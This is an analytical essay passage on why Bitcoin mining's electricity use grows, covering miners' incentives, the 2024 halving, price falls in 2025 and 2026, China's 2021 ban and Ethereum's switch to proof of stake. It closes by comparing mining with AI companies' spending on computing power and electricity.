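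Roscoe (2023) asks how far the good behaviour of public blockchains depends on "widespread and carefully managed greed". Bitcoin clearly depends on it to some extent, because its software can't produce guesses unless someone wants the reward enough to run a machine.

Miners easily pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because they change their behaviour when the payoff from using electricity for mining changes. In August 2023, during a heatwave in Texas, the mining company Riot Platforms earned about $32 million in credits for cutting its power use, more than three times the value of the coins it mined that month. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes another example, miners' moves into AI computing.

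Miners also plan on a large scale. Nakamoto wrote in a forum post, *Re: Bitcoin minting is thermodynamically perverse*, that mining should end up wherever it was cheapest, perhaps in cold places where people heat their homes with electricity. Miners did look for cheap places, but mostly to build industrial sites. Swanson (2014), in *Bitcoins*, mentions Canada, northern Europe and Moses Lake in Washington State. London Review of Books' *Pick a nonce and try a hash* describes a mine in Inner Mongolia with more than 20,000 machines, run by a subsidiary of the manufacturer Bitmain. At about two kilowatts each, the machines would have drawn at least 40 megawatts. Building a site like that requires arranging land, power and money in advance.

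People who suspect that someone controls mining often point to the mining pools. In June 2014 the pool GHash.IO briefly had more than half of the network's hash rate, and afterwards it promised to stay below 40%. In 2024 and 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together found roughly half of all blocks. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) observes that users must trust pools not to collude. Gazi (2025) discusses centralisation in how blockchains reach agreement and how people govern them, under the heading of a "paradox of decentralization".

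This concentration matters for the safety of payments because a pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into its blocks. The operators of two large pools could delay payments they disliked or attempt an attack. But most of the machines belong to the pools' members, who pay for the electricity and can move to another pool. The operator doesn't decide how many machines members buy.

Ownership of the machines is much less concentrated. In 2025 even the largest listed mining companies each had only a single-digit percentage of the network. More concentrated ownership would in any case reduce electricity use, as having fewer miners does in the contest model. The model's condition for when a miner stops adding machines also covers miners of different sizes:

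R(H − hᵢ)/H² = cᵢ

Write xᵢ for the miner's share of the network, hᵢ/H. Multiplying both sides by hᵢ shows that the miner spends R·xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) a day. Since the shares add up to 1, all the miners together spend

R(1 − Σxᵢ²)

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If one company owned 30% of the machines, another owned 20%, and very small miners owned the rest, the index would be 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and miners would spend 87% of the reward. If all the miners were very small, they would spend nearly 100%.

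A dominant miner that wanted money would therefore reduce the total. One that wanted control of the ledger might buy more machines than was profitable, but it would have to keep covering the loss.

Mining companies do try to influence governments. In February 2024 Riot and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued the US government to stop a compulsory survey of miners' electricity use. A judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the government agreed to drop it and destroy the data. Trade groups also opposed the Biden administration's 2023 proposal for a tax of up to 30% on miners' electricity, which Congress never passed. In June 2024 executives from several American mining companies met Donald Trump, who was then running for president. He said afterwards that he wanted all the remaining bitcoin to be mined in the United States.

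Political influence is useful for many later plans, so efforts like these may well count as power-seeking. They make it hard to maintain that mining grew without anyone seeking power, at least in recent years. But they don't show that anyone was aiming to increase total mining, because American miners had reason enough to oppose an American tax that would have hurt them and helped their foreign competitors.

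Such lobbying can still affect how much electricity miners use in total. If every miner in the world had to pay a 30% tax on electricity, and miners kept spending the same share of the reward on electricity, including the tax, they would use about 23% less. Miners who block taxes and regulations in many countries may keep the total higher by keeping electricity cheap. But that is a side effect, and under free entry they wouldn't keep much of the gain.

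One can also apply Kenton and colleagues' test to what miners want. Imagine that a miner with 10% of the network learns that whenever it turns on a new machine, a competitor will turn off an equally powerful one, so its purchases no longer raise the total hash rate. If it had been buying machines to raise the total, it would have no reason to continue. A miner that wants money would be more eager to buy, because a new machine would no longer reduce the income of its existing ones. Each extra unit of hash rate would earn R/H instead of 0.9R/H, about 11% more. Miners normally just tolerate a larger total, since they would all gain from cutting back together.

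Machine makers sell more when mining grows, so they want miners to have more money to spend. That makes them look like a better candidate, but if the reward limits total spending, they compete with power companies for a share of it and have no reason to want miners to spend it on electricity. Suppose machine makers raised their prices enough to increase hardware's share of total cost from 25% to 35%. At $60,000 a coin, and with electricity still making up 80% of the remaining costs, mining would use about 102 terawatt-hours a year instead of 118.

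### Coin buyers and the designer

Miners can't spend much unless people value the coins, and Swanson accordingly traces mining's energy use back to demand for bitcoin.

Existing holders pay for part of bitcoin mining without noticing. About 20.1 million coins exist, and miners receive another 164,250 a year, so the supply grows by about 0.8% a year. If the total value of all coins stays the same, someone with $10,000 worth of bitcoin loses about $82 a year to miners. At $60,000 a coin, under the same assumptions as before, mining uses about 5,900 kilowatt-hours a year per existing coin.

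Buying one coin barely changes how much electricity miners use, because a purchase affects mining only by raising the price, and a single coin hardly raises it. If a large fund bought enough to raise the price by 1% permanently, miners would eventually use about 1.2 terawatt-hours more a year. The fund's managers would presumably be hoping for a profit and might never have considered the electricity.

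Nakamoto did consider Bitcoin's energy use. CoinDesk's *Satoshi Anticipated Bitcoin Energy Debate in Email Thread With Early Collaborators* (2024) covers emails released by Martti Malmi, who worked on the early code. According to the Bitcoin Institute's page on one of these emails, from May 2009, Nakamoto thought that mining might come to use significant energy but would still cost far less than banking. Nakamoto wrote in the email that it would be ironic "if we end up having to choose between economic liberty and conservation", and that proof of work was "unfortunately" the only method that would make Bitcoin work as intended.

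In another post in the forum thread on whether minting was thermodynamically perverse, Nakamoto added that the cost of producing a little more gold tends to stay near gold's price. Gold mining was a waste, Nakamoto wrote, but a much smaller one than not having gold as a means of exchange, and Bitcoin would probably be similar. Nakamoto was defending the cost of mining bitcoin while conceding that it would grow with the price.

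Others had the information to guess how large it might become. Bailey and Warmke quote a message that the cryptographer Hal Finney wrote within days of the software's release in January 2009. Finney imagined Bitcoin becoming the world's main payment system and calculated that each coin would then be worth about $10 million. At that price, and with the same assumptions about costs, today's subsidy would pay for about 19,700 terawatt-hours a year, roughly three-quarters of the world's electricity, and the 2009 subsidy would pay for sixteen times as much. Electricity would become far more expensive long before miners could buy that much, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show that if Bitcoin succeeded on that scale, its energy use would depend heavily on how quickly the subsidy shrank.

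Bailey and Warmke also argue that Nakamoto encouraged the growth in price. The number of new coins doesn't respond to demand, so changes in demand cause large changes in price, which attract publicity and more buyers. They call this a "greed exploitation device" and suspect Nakamoto designed it deliberately. After the news site Slashdot covered Bitcoin in July 2010, the price rose tenfold within days, from $0.008 to $0.08. If they are right, Nakamoto wanted wider use of the currency and accepted higher energy use as a consequence.

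Nakamoto, the designer, therefore comes closer than any miner to having chosen the outcome. Nakamoto intended mining to be costly, knew that the cost could grow, and wrote the rules that tied it to bitcoin's price. But no rule set the total cost, and Nakamoto had no special power over Bitcoin after leaving. Since then, node operators have been free to adopt different rules if enough of them agree. Bailey and Warmke accept that Bitcoin consists of people as well as machines, but deny that any of those people has it "on a leash".

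Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when something harmful happens and those involved seem to bear too little responsibility for it. People disagree about whether mining's electricity use is harmful on balance. If it is, treating the network as the responsible agent wouldn't close the gap, because the network, unlike the people involved, can't consider reasons or pay compensation. A driver is partly responsible for a car's fumes without wanting to produce any. Similarly, blaming Nakamoto, miners or coin buyers for the electricity use doesn't require showing that they wanted the total to be high.

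## What happened to mining when prices fell, China banned it and Ethereum abandoned it

Miners' motives are hard to observe, but their response to falling rewards is easier to see. If mining grew because somebody wanted the machines and the power for possible later uses, the owners should keep them after mining stops paying, and resist attempts to shut them down. If it grew only because it paid, it should shrink as the reward falls and stop when the reward ends.

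In practice these predictions overlap, because an owner who cares only about money will keep a machine running as long as it covers its power bill, and may accept a few weeks of losses to avoid the trouble of closing and reopening a site. A slow response is therefore weak evidence either way, though years of losses would be hard to explain by a profit motive.

Three events affected miners in different ways. The fall in the coin price from late 2025 cut the value of the reward. China's ban in 2021 did not change the reward, but it outlawed mining in the country where about half of it took place. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped paying miners in September 2022.

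### How good the electricity figures are

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated mining's electricity use at 138 terawatt-hours a year for June 2024 and about 190 for December 2025. Both figures are based largely on surveys in which mining firms report what they run. The first survey covered 49 firms with about 48% of the hash rate. The second, whose results are still preliminary, covered a little more than half of the hash rate, according to TheEnergyMag. Miners who don't answer surveys may differ from those who do. American firms were overrepresented in the first survey, and the second reached more miners in countries with plentiful hydropower, such as Ethiopia.

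Electricity use rose by 38% between the two estimates. The hash rate nearly doubled, from 557 to about 1,066 exahashes per second (an exahash is a quintillion guesses), so each guess must have used about 28% less electricity. Bitcoin's price also rose by a little under 40%, from roughly $65,000 to about $90,000. The energy formula gives the same increase in electricity use if the price of electricity and the share of the reward that miners spend on it stay constant. The figures are rough, so the closeness of the match is probably partly a coincidence, and two data points can't establish a relationship.

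The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's better-known daily index can't confirm the formula by itself, because it assumes that miners run only profitable machines. The Centre says it starts from a list of more than 100 machine models and removes any that would lose money on electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour. It then averages the efficiency of the rest, giving newer models more weight, multiplies by the hash rate and adds 10% for cooling and other overheads.

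Suppose the network makes 1,000 exahashes per second, half on machines that use 20 joules per trillion hashes and half on machines that use 30. Before overheads, it draws 25 gigawatts. Then the coin price falls and the 30-joule machines become unprofitable. The index drops them from its list and calculates as if the 20-joule machines made all the hashes. Its estimate falls by 20%, to 20 gigawatts, even if every owner has left every machine running.

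The assumption has gone wrong in both directions. The index shows no electricity use before 18 July 2010 because there are no earlier price data from which to calculate a profit. Yet the Centre thinks people were running the equivalent of up to 85 ordinary processors just before that date, though they could hardly sell the coins. Neumueller (2023) describes the opposite error in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*. When mining paid very well, nearly any old machine counted as profitable to run, so for December 2017 the index assumed that most of the devices in use were models from 2013 and 2014. It gave old machines too much weight again in 2021, when some firms were keeping new ones in warehouses because they had nowhere to plug them in. The Centre changed the weighting in 2023.

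Hash rate is a better check because estimating it requires no assumption about profit. Nobody measures it directly, but at difficulty D a block takes about D × 2³² guesses, so if blocks arrive every t seconds on average,

H ≈ D × 2³²/t

Miners find 144 blocks on a normal day, but luck moves that number by about 12, so a daily estimate of hash rate is uncertain by around 8%. Over the 2,016 blocks between difficulty adjustments, the uncertainty is about 2%. Reports of a sudden crash or record in hash rate often rely on a single day and are worth checking against the difficulty.

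### The halving of April 2024

When the subsidy halved on 20 April 2024, with the coin price near $64,000, miners' income from new coins fell from about $58 million a day to $29 million. The difficulty fell by only about 10%, from 88.1 trillion in late April to 79.5 trillion in early July, and by the end of July it was above its old level, although the price had barely changed. If miners had been spending all of the earlier reward, they should eventually have cut that spending by about half.

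This suggests that mining doesn't follow the reward closely, but at five cents a kilowatt-hour, a typical machine still earned more than its electricity cost. Electricity took a little over a third of miners' income before the halving and about two-thirds afterwards, so those who kept mining weren't necessarily doing so at a loss.

Mining had been unusually profitable because the coin price had more than doubled since the previous autumn, faster than miners could install new machines. Miners also knew when the halving was coming. Someone who ordered a machine at the start of 2024 could expect only a few months of income at the old rate and had to decide whether the machine would be profitable at the new one, so many buyers had allowed for the cut before it happened.

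Miners did retire old hardware. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance projected that machines providing 61.8 exahashes per second, about 11% of the hash rate, would leave the network by the end of 2024. New machines more than replaced them, and the year ended with the network at 796 exahashes per second and bitcoin's price at $93,390. At that price the daily subsidy was worth $42 million, down from $58 million in early April. Mining could grow despite the smaller reward because miners had initially been spending far less than the reward could cover.

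### The decline of 2025 and 2026

The next fall in income was not scheduled in advance. Bitcoin reached about $126,000 in October 2025 and had lost half of that by the middle of 2026, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Record Low* (2025) reported signs that some operators were already unplugging machines in November 2025. The table combines that article's November price with later figures from ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) and BTC Mining Markets. The third column applies the formula for H, assuming ten-minute blocks.

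| Date | Difficulty (trillions) | Matching hash rate (exahashes per second) | Coin price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 (peak difficulty) | 156 | 1,117 | about $83,000 on 22 November |
| 25 July 2026 | 126.2 | 904 | about $63,100 on 31 July |
| 29 October 2026 | 148.4 | 1,062 | $81,287 |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.8 | 965 | $64,115 |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.1 | 1,039 | $59,864 |

The difficulty reached its lowest point in June 2026, when a single adjustment cut it by 10.09% to 124.93 trillion, 19.9% below the peak. ChinaTechNews ranks this as the third-deepest decline since specialised chips became standard, after those that followed China's ban and the 2018 price slump. Between late July and late October, the price recovered by 29% and the difficulty by 18%.

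The connection between price and hash rate can disappear over a few weeks. Between 14 and 27 November the price fell by 7%, but the hash rate rose enough to reverse most of the previous drop in difficulty. Luck could account for about three percentage points of such a rise. Miners also switch machines off when local electricity is expensive and back on when it is cheap, and machines they ordered months earlier keep arriving.

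Even after the partial recovery, there was less mining than a year before. In late November, Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Price Today* that the analytics firm Glassnode had flagged an annual decline in the hash rate. The difficulty had already fallen below its level of a year earlier during the summer, which had happened only once before in Bitcoin's history, after the Chinese ban of 2021.

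When the price halved, the hash rate thus fell by only about a fifth. Electricity use probably fell by a larger share, because the machines that were switched off were the least efficient. Early in 2026, old machines making 252 exahashes per second went offline, while the network shrank by only about 62, according to Hashrate Index figures quoted by ForkLog. If both figures cover the same months, miners must have switched on other machines making about 190 exahashes per second. The real machines were a mixture, but as an illustration, suppose the old ones used 23 joules per trillion guesses and the new ones 13.5, the ratings of two Bitmain models that Belov (2026) compares in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. Power demand would then have fallen by about 3.2 gigawatts, or 28 terawatt-hours a year. That is 15% of Cambridge's December estimate, from a 6% fall in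 hash rate.

Belov's comparison also shows that owners of less efficient machines are under pressure now. On 6 December 2026 a machine making a quadrillion guesses per second earned $19.04 a day, a record low. At that day's mining difficulty, this implies a coin price of about $44,000. With electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, the newer Bitmain model earned $5.14 a day and its electricity cost $4.37, while the older one earned $2.28 and its electricity cost $3.31. At that electricity price, a machine covers its power bill only if it uses less than about 16 joules per trillion guesses. Cambridge's preliminary estimate of the average in December 2025 was about 20.

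If the price stays there and the profit model is right, a large part of the network should switch off over the following months. The 6 December estimate was that the next adjustment would cut difficulty by 6.59%. Falling difficulty raises the income of the machines still running, so some of those above 16 joules will stay on.

Some miners keep mining at a loss. The investment firm CoinShares estimated in March 2026 that 15% to 20% of the world's mining machines were losing money. Their owners might value the machines for reasons other than profit, but they might also have power contracts that charge them whether or not they use the electricity, or hope that the price will recover. Mining in the hope of a recovery is still a response to an expected reward, though the forecast may be bad.

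Listed miners' bitcoin sales fit profit-seeking better than hoarding. They sold more than 32,000 bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Riot Platforms sold 3,778 while producing only 1,473. Coins are much easier to put to another use than mining chips, so a miner that mainly wanted to keep its options open would have had some reason to hold them. But such a miner might still have sold coins to pay bills or to exchange them for something more useful.

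A rival explanation for the whole decline is that AI companies offered more for the same power. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) explains the second-quarter shutdowns this way, and it is clearly right about some companies. Figures in TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) show that the network lost 114 exahashes per second between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the listed miners it tracked lost 49. Even if AI caused all of the listed miners' net loss, more than half of the network's decline came from other miners, whose combined hashrate fell by about 9%.

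AI didn't cause all of the listed miners' lost hash rate. Cango's fell from 44.8 exahashes per second to an estimated 16.5 as it retired inefficient machines, leased out computing power and moved to cheaper regions. Philpot considers low mining income the main cause and AI an additional, longer-term change.

Miners pursue profit in both explanations, which differ on what happens to the electricity. A miner who closes a site frees its electricity for others, while one who converts it to another use keeps the grid connection and may use more electricity than before. A falling hash rate therefore shows that mining is shrinking, but not that mining companies are giving up resources.

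### China's ban

In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks provincial authorities ordered mines to close. By most accounts the Bitcoin network lost about half of its computing power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57.47 exahashes per second, though only for a single day, 27 June. Mining difficulty fell 45%, from about 25 trillion in mid-May to 13.7 trillion in mid-July. That drop included a 28% cut on 3 July, the largest in Bitcoin's history.

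The hash rate took about six months to recover. By 21 December it was at 193.64 exahashes per second, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11.

Much of the new capacity was in the United States, whose hash rate rose from 42.74 exahashes per second in August 2021 to 70.97 in January 2022. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had just over half of the US total. Kazakhstan also attracted many Chinese miners and reached 27.31 exahashes per second in October. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then forced miners there to stop for a time, and the government raised their taxes. Russia's reported hash rate fell from 13.56 to 8.74 exahashes per second between August and January, despite its cheap energy and long border with China. The Cambridge Centre suggests that political risk put miners off.

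Mining lost half its capacity, moved to other countries and grew back larger. Three ordinary incentives are enough to produce this pattern, though the total alone looks like what one might expect from an agent protecting itself.

The owners of the Chinese machines had no other use for them, so shipping them abroad was worthwhile if the machines could earn more than the move cost. Because difficulty fell, a miner in Texas earned about 83% more coins per day in late July than in mid-May without adding machines. This gave miners outside China a reason to expand even if no Chinese machine ever reached them. The coin price also rose, from about $35,000 at the low point to nearly $49,000 on 21 December. Without that rise, the recovery might have been slower or incomplete, so it can't be attributed entirely to the network's ability to withstand a ban.

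None of this required anyone to care whether Bitcoin survived. Individual firms did plan to save their own businesses, which is a kind of self-preservation, but they were also glad to take their competitors' share. The recovery showed little sign of coordination. Some miners crowded into Kazakhstan until electricity ran short, and others bought machines they had no space for. The American expansion had started before the crackdown, and the US share of the network doubled in the first half of 2021.

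Banning mining everywhere at once would separate the two explanations. Miners who wanted only money would stop once fines and seizures cost them more than mining earned, while an agent determined to preserve the network would accept losses to keep some machines running. China's ban can't separate them because mining remained legal and profitable in many other places.

Mining also remained profitable in China. The country's reported hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 exahashes per second in September, 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre locates miners by the internet addresses that mining pools record. It thinks it likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid their location behind foreign servers until they felt safe enough to use local ones. Such rerouting probably also explains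 why Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizeable mining industries when the Centre knew of none. If so, the ban stopped less mining than the country figures suggested, and some of the apparent migration out of China never happened.

Covert miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites. They were literally resisting shutdown, but a miner who wants only money would do the same if it were profitable. Suppose a hidden site earns $10,000 a month after its power bill and has a 3% chance each month of a police raid that costs the owner $200,000 in machines. The expected loss is $6,000 a month, so the owner continues. If the coin price falls and the site earns only $5,000 a month, the owner should quit, even though a raid is no more likely than before.

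China's share of the network has since fallen, as this reasoning would suggest. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put it at 14.1%, or 145 exahashes per second, in late 2025. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 12.2%, or 115 exahashes per second. China's hashrate therefore fell by 21%, while that of the whole network fell by about 9%. But enforcement may have become stricter at the same time. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentions rumours of police raids, and Philpot attributes the decline partly to pressure in Xinjiang. Country estimates for an illegal industry are also less reliable than the world total.

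Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose from 5 to 6 exahashes per second over the quarter. Most of the country's mining is state-run, according to a specialist whom Philpot quotes, and the ban mainly protects the household grid from private miners. Here one powerful organisation, the state, does restrict others' access to a resource while using it itself, but Venezuela accounts for less than 1% of the network.

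### Ethereum's switch to proof of stake

When prices fell and when China banned mining, those who kept mining could still earn large rewards. Ethereum, by contrast, stopped issuing coins to miners on 15 September 2022, when an upgrade known as the Merge replaced proof of work with proof of stake.

Under the new rules, a participant called a validator pledges at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. Every twelve seconds the software picks a validator at random to add a block, with chances proportional to the ether pledged, and other validators vote on the block. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of the pledge. A faster computer doesn't improve a validator's chances, so validators have no reason to use more electricity than it takes to keep an ordinary machine online.

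The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute, working for the Ethereum software company ConsenSys, estimated that Ethereum's electricity use fell by 99.988%, from about 23 terawatt-hours a year to 0.0026. The later figure is fairly reliable because the institute measured the power draw of typical computers and multiplied it by the number of nodes. The earlier one is less certain because it came from a model of the mining hardware, which nobody had metered. But if mining had used only half as much electricity, the fall would still have been 99.98%.

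Miners left Ethereum after the Merge because mining no longer earned ether, though people wanted money as much as before. People still compete for new coins, but they now do it by pledging ether instead of running mining machines. They had pledged about 14 million ether by the time of the switch and more than 35 million by late 2025. Each additional validator lowers the rate of return for the others, much as each additional machine does in mining. The incentive still draws in resources on a large scale, but owners can later withdraw the coins they pledge.

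Many miners opposed the change. They had spent billions of dollars on graphics cards and on chips made for Ethereum's puzzle. But Ethereum's developers had planned to drop proof of work since the network's early days, and in 2015 they added a feature, known as the difficulty bomb, to make mining gradually impractical and push everyone to upgrade. They postponed it several times while they finished the new system. If the old network had been an agent trying to preserve its mining, it would be odd for its rules to include a feature meant to end it.

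Some miners moved their machines to other currencies, mainly Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum in 2016 and used nearly the same puzzle. Its hash rate rose severalfold around the day of the Merge, then lost much of the gain over the following weeks. Ethereum had been paying miners roughly $20 million a day, while Ethereum Classic paid well under $1 million. As miners arrived, each machine's share of that sum shrank until it no longer covered most miners' electricity. Other owners sold their graphics cards to gamers or rented them out for other kinds of computing. Some of the saved electricity therefore went to other uses, but the smaller currencies could support only a small fraction of the old mining industry.

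A group associated with the Chinese miner Chandler Guo tried to keep mining going by releasing a version of the software without the switch to proof of stake. This version, called EthereumPoW, started running within a day of the Merge, and everyone who had owned ether received the same number of the new coins. But Tether and Circle, the issuers of the two largest dollar-backed tokens, had already said they would honour only the tokens on the proof-of-stake network, which made the copies on EthereumPoW nearly worthless. Most applications and their users also stayed with the proof-of-stake network. By the end of 2022 an EthereumPoW coin was worth about $3, compared with around $1,200 for an ether.

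The EthereumPoW fork was an organised attempt to resist a shutdown by miners with an obvious financial interest in continuing. It failed because they could keep producing blocks but couldn't make anyone value the coins. If miners had wanted computing power for its own sake, more of them might have kept running at a loss on EthereumPoW or Ethereum Classic. Few did so on a scale noticeable in the totals.

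The Merge also required planning. Developers worked on it for years, ran the new system alongside the old one from December 2020, and persuaded exchanges, node operators and application developers to switch together. The unplanned growth in electricity use ended because the developers decided to end it and enough others agreed.

### Why Bitcoin still uses proof of work

Bitcoin could in principle make the same change, but agreement would be harder to reach. Ethereum had a well-known founder, a foundation that paid for research, and a long-standing plan that people had accepted when they joined. Nobody has had comparable authority over Bitcoin since Nakamoto left, so a change succeeds only if enough users adopt it.

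Many users don't want this particular change. They think the cost of mining makes the ledger hard to rewrite, and object that proof of stake gives the most influence to those who already own the most coins. In March 2022 Greenpeace and other environmental groups began a campaign to change Bitcoin's code, but they didn't persuade its developers. A founder of Ripple, a rival cryptocurrency company, partly funded the campaign.

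If Bitcoin dropped proof of work, its miners would lose more than Ethereum's did, because their chips have no use in gaming or AI. But miners can't impose rules on everyone else. In 2017, companies and pools with more than 80% of the hash rate backed a plan to double the limit on block size, then abandoned it when many users and node operators refused to go along. Bitcoin keeps proof of work mainly because the people who hold and use the coins accept it.

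Aronoff proposes a smaller change that would keep proof of work but limit the reward for extra hash rate. Under *Targeted Nakamoto*, the software would estimate the hash rate from the difficulty and the time between blocks, and compare it with a target range. If the hash rate was above the range, the software would cap what a miner could receive per block and lower the cap at every difficulty adjustment until the hash rate came back into range. If it was below the range, making an attack too cheap, the software would guarantee miners a minimum payment and raise that minimum in the same way.

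The first cap is the median block reward multiplied by τ, a number below 1, and each further step multiplies the cap by τ again. With τ = 0.9 and a reward of 3.125 coins, miners could receive at most 2.81 coins, then 2.53, then 2.28. After seven steps, or about 14 weeks, they would get less than half the original reward, enough to offset a doubling of the coin price. Existing holders would receive the withheld coins, and pay for the minimum, in proportion to their balances. The total would fall even if miners stayed as interested in money as they are now.

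The scheme is not ready to use. As written, the formula for raising the cap multiplies it by 1 − τ, which would lower it, and Aronoff leaves the best choice of these numbers to later research. Aronoff also doesn't say what the target range should be, since setting it requires putting a price on both carbon emissions and the risk of an attack. A fixed range would reduce electricity use as chips improved, but it would also make an attack cheaper. Correcting for this would require feeding outside data on chips and power prices into the software, and many Bitcoin users object to relying on an outside source.

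Aronoff asked developers, miners and exchange operators which features a proposal should leave alone. The resulting list includes proof of work, the difficulty adjustment and the total supply of coins. It also includes a rule against hard forks, which are changes that older versions of the software would reject. *Targeted Nakamoto* breaks this rule because the minimum payment may require more new coins in a block than the present schedule allows. Node operators would therefore have to agree to new software, as they would for proof of stake.

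## Whether competition for AI computing power works like mining

Some of the power that mining companies gave up in 2026 went to AI data centres. In both industries, competitors buy machines partly to keep up with each other, and electricity use rises without anyone setting the total. But when all miners add machines, they soon share the same number of coins as before, whereas AI companies that all add machines can serve more customers and train better models.

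### How much AI companies are buying

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending on buildings and equipment that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported to investors. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the expected full-year total is more than 70 times what Bitcoin miners earn in a year at $60,000 a coin.

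The spending takes up most of the cash these companies generate. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year ending September 2025 to $62 billion in the year ending September 2026. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI model developers, own few chips and rent most of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew faster, about seventeenfold, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with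 $433 million in all of 2023. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The agency expected the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 from one of the agency's newer scenarios.

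AI chips account for only part of this. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours, a little under half of what miners were using. If AI keeps growing at its present rate, it will soon use more electricity than mining.

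### The cost of being late

A miner who waits a year to buy machines loses a year's income but then competes on equal terms, because nobody's past guesses count towards the next block. Some AI executives think they would lose much more by waiting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer in 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. In his example, Meta plans for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) to arrive in five years, but it arrives in three (Fortune, 2025).

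Whether this is good reasoning depends on the odds and on how much a late company would lose. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds early and superintelligence comes late, and loses L if it builds late and superintelligence comes early. If p is the chance that it comes early, building early is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × $200 billion

If p is 20%, L has to be more than $800 billion. That was less than half of Meta's market value at the time, so a board that thought the company's future was at stake could reasonably approve the spending, even if it expected an 80% chance that the money would be wasted.

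Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also speaks of a "once in a lifetime opportunity" in remarks Fitzgerald quotes, but he justifies the spending by customers' demand for cloud services. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's latest calls with investors. Executives have to justify large bills on such calls, so their statements are weak evidence about what would happen to a company that fell behind. The statements do suggest at least two contests, one for a breakthrough and one for ordinary customers.

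### Which parts of the mining model carry over

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | AI computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize | A fixed number of coins a day | Revenue that can grow with computing power, and perhaps a large prize for the leader |
| Effect of a rival's new machines | Everyone else gets fewer coins | Others may lose customers, but new uses appear as well |
| Automatic correction | Difficulty adjustment | None, though shortages slow growth |
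| Returns to scale | Coins in proportion to guesses | High fixed cost of training, and a small lead may win many customers |
| Competitors | Anyone with a machine | A few very large companies and their tenants |
| Use of the output | Guesses protect the ledger, but have no other use | People and firms pay for the results |

The biggest difference from mining is the prize, which is growing in AI. According to the IEA, the major AI providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year and their active users threefold. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

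A small change to the mining model takes this into account. Let companies divide revenue in proportion to their computing power, as miners do, but let total revenue be V × H^β, where H is now the total computing power, V is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1. In mining, β is 0, because more guesses bring in no more coins. If n equal companies each choose the most profitable amount, total spending is

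cH = revenue × [1 − (1 − β)/n]

With β = 0, this is the miners' formula. With β = 0.5, quadrupling computing power doubles revenue. A single company would then spend half its revenue on computing, while five competing companies would together spend 90% of theirs and use about 3.2 times as much computing power. Competition still raises the total, but even a single company would need a large amount of computing power, whereas a lone miner needs only a laptop.

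The extra computing power also benefits customers. In this example, the single company limits supply because it can charge more when computing is scarce, so its customers pay more and get less. Comparing total computing power with what a single owner would choose is therefore a poor test of waste in AI, though the same comparison is useful in mining.

Better chips also affect miners and AI companies differently. Halving the cost of a guess leaves miners' total spending unchanged. In the example with β = 0.5, halving the cost of computing makes companies use four times as much of it, so their spending doubles. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year recently, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the types of task had stayed the same, data centres would have been doing at least 15 times as many. But people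 also moved to tasks that use more energy, such as making videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer.

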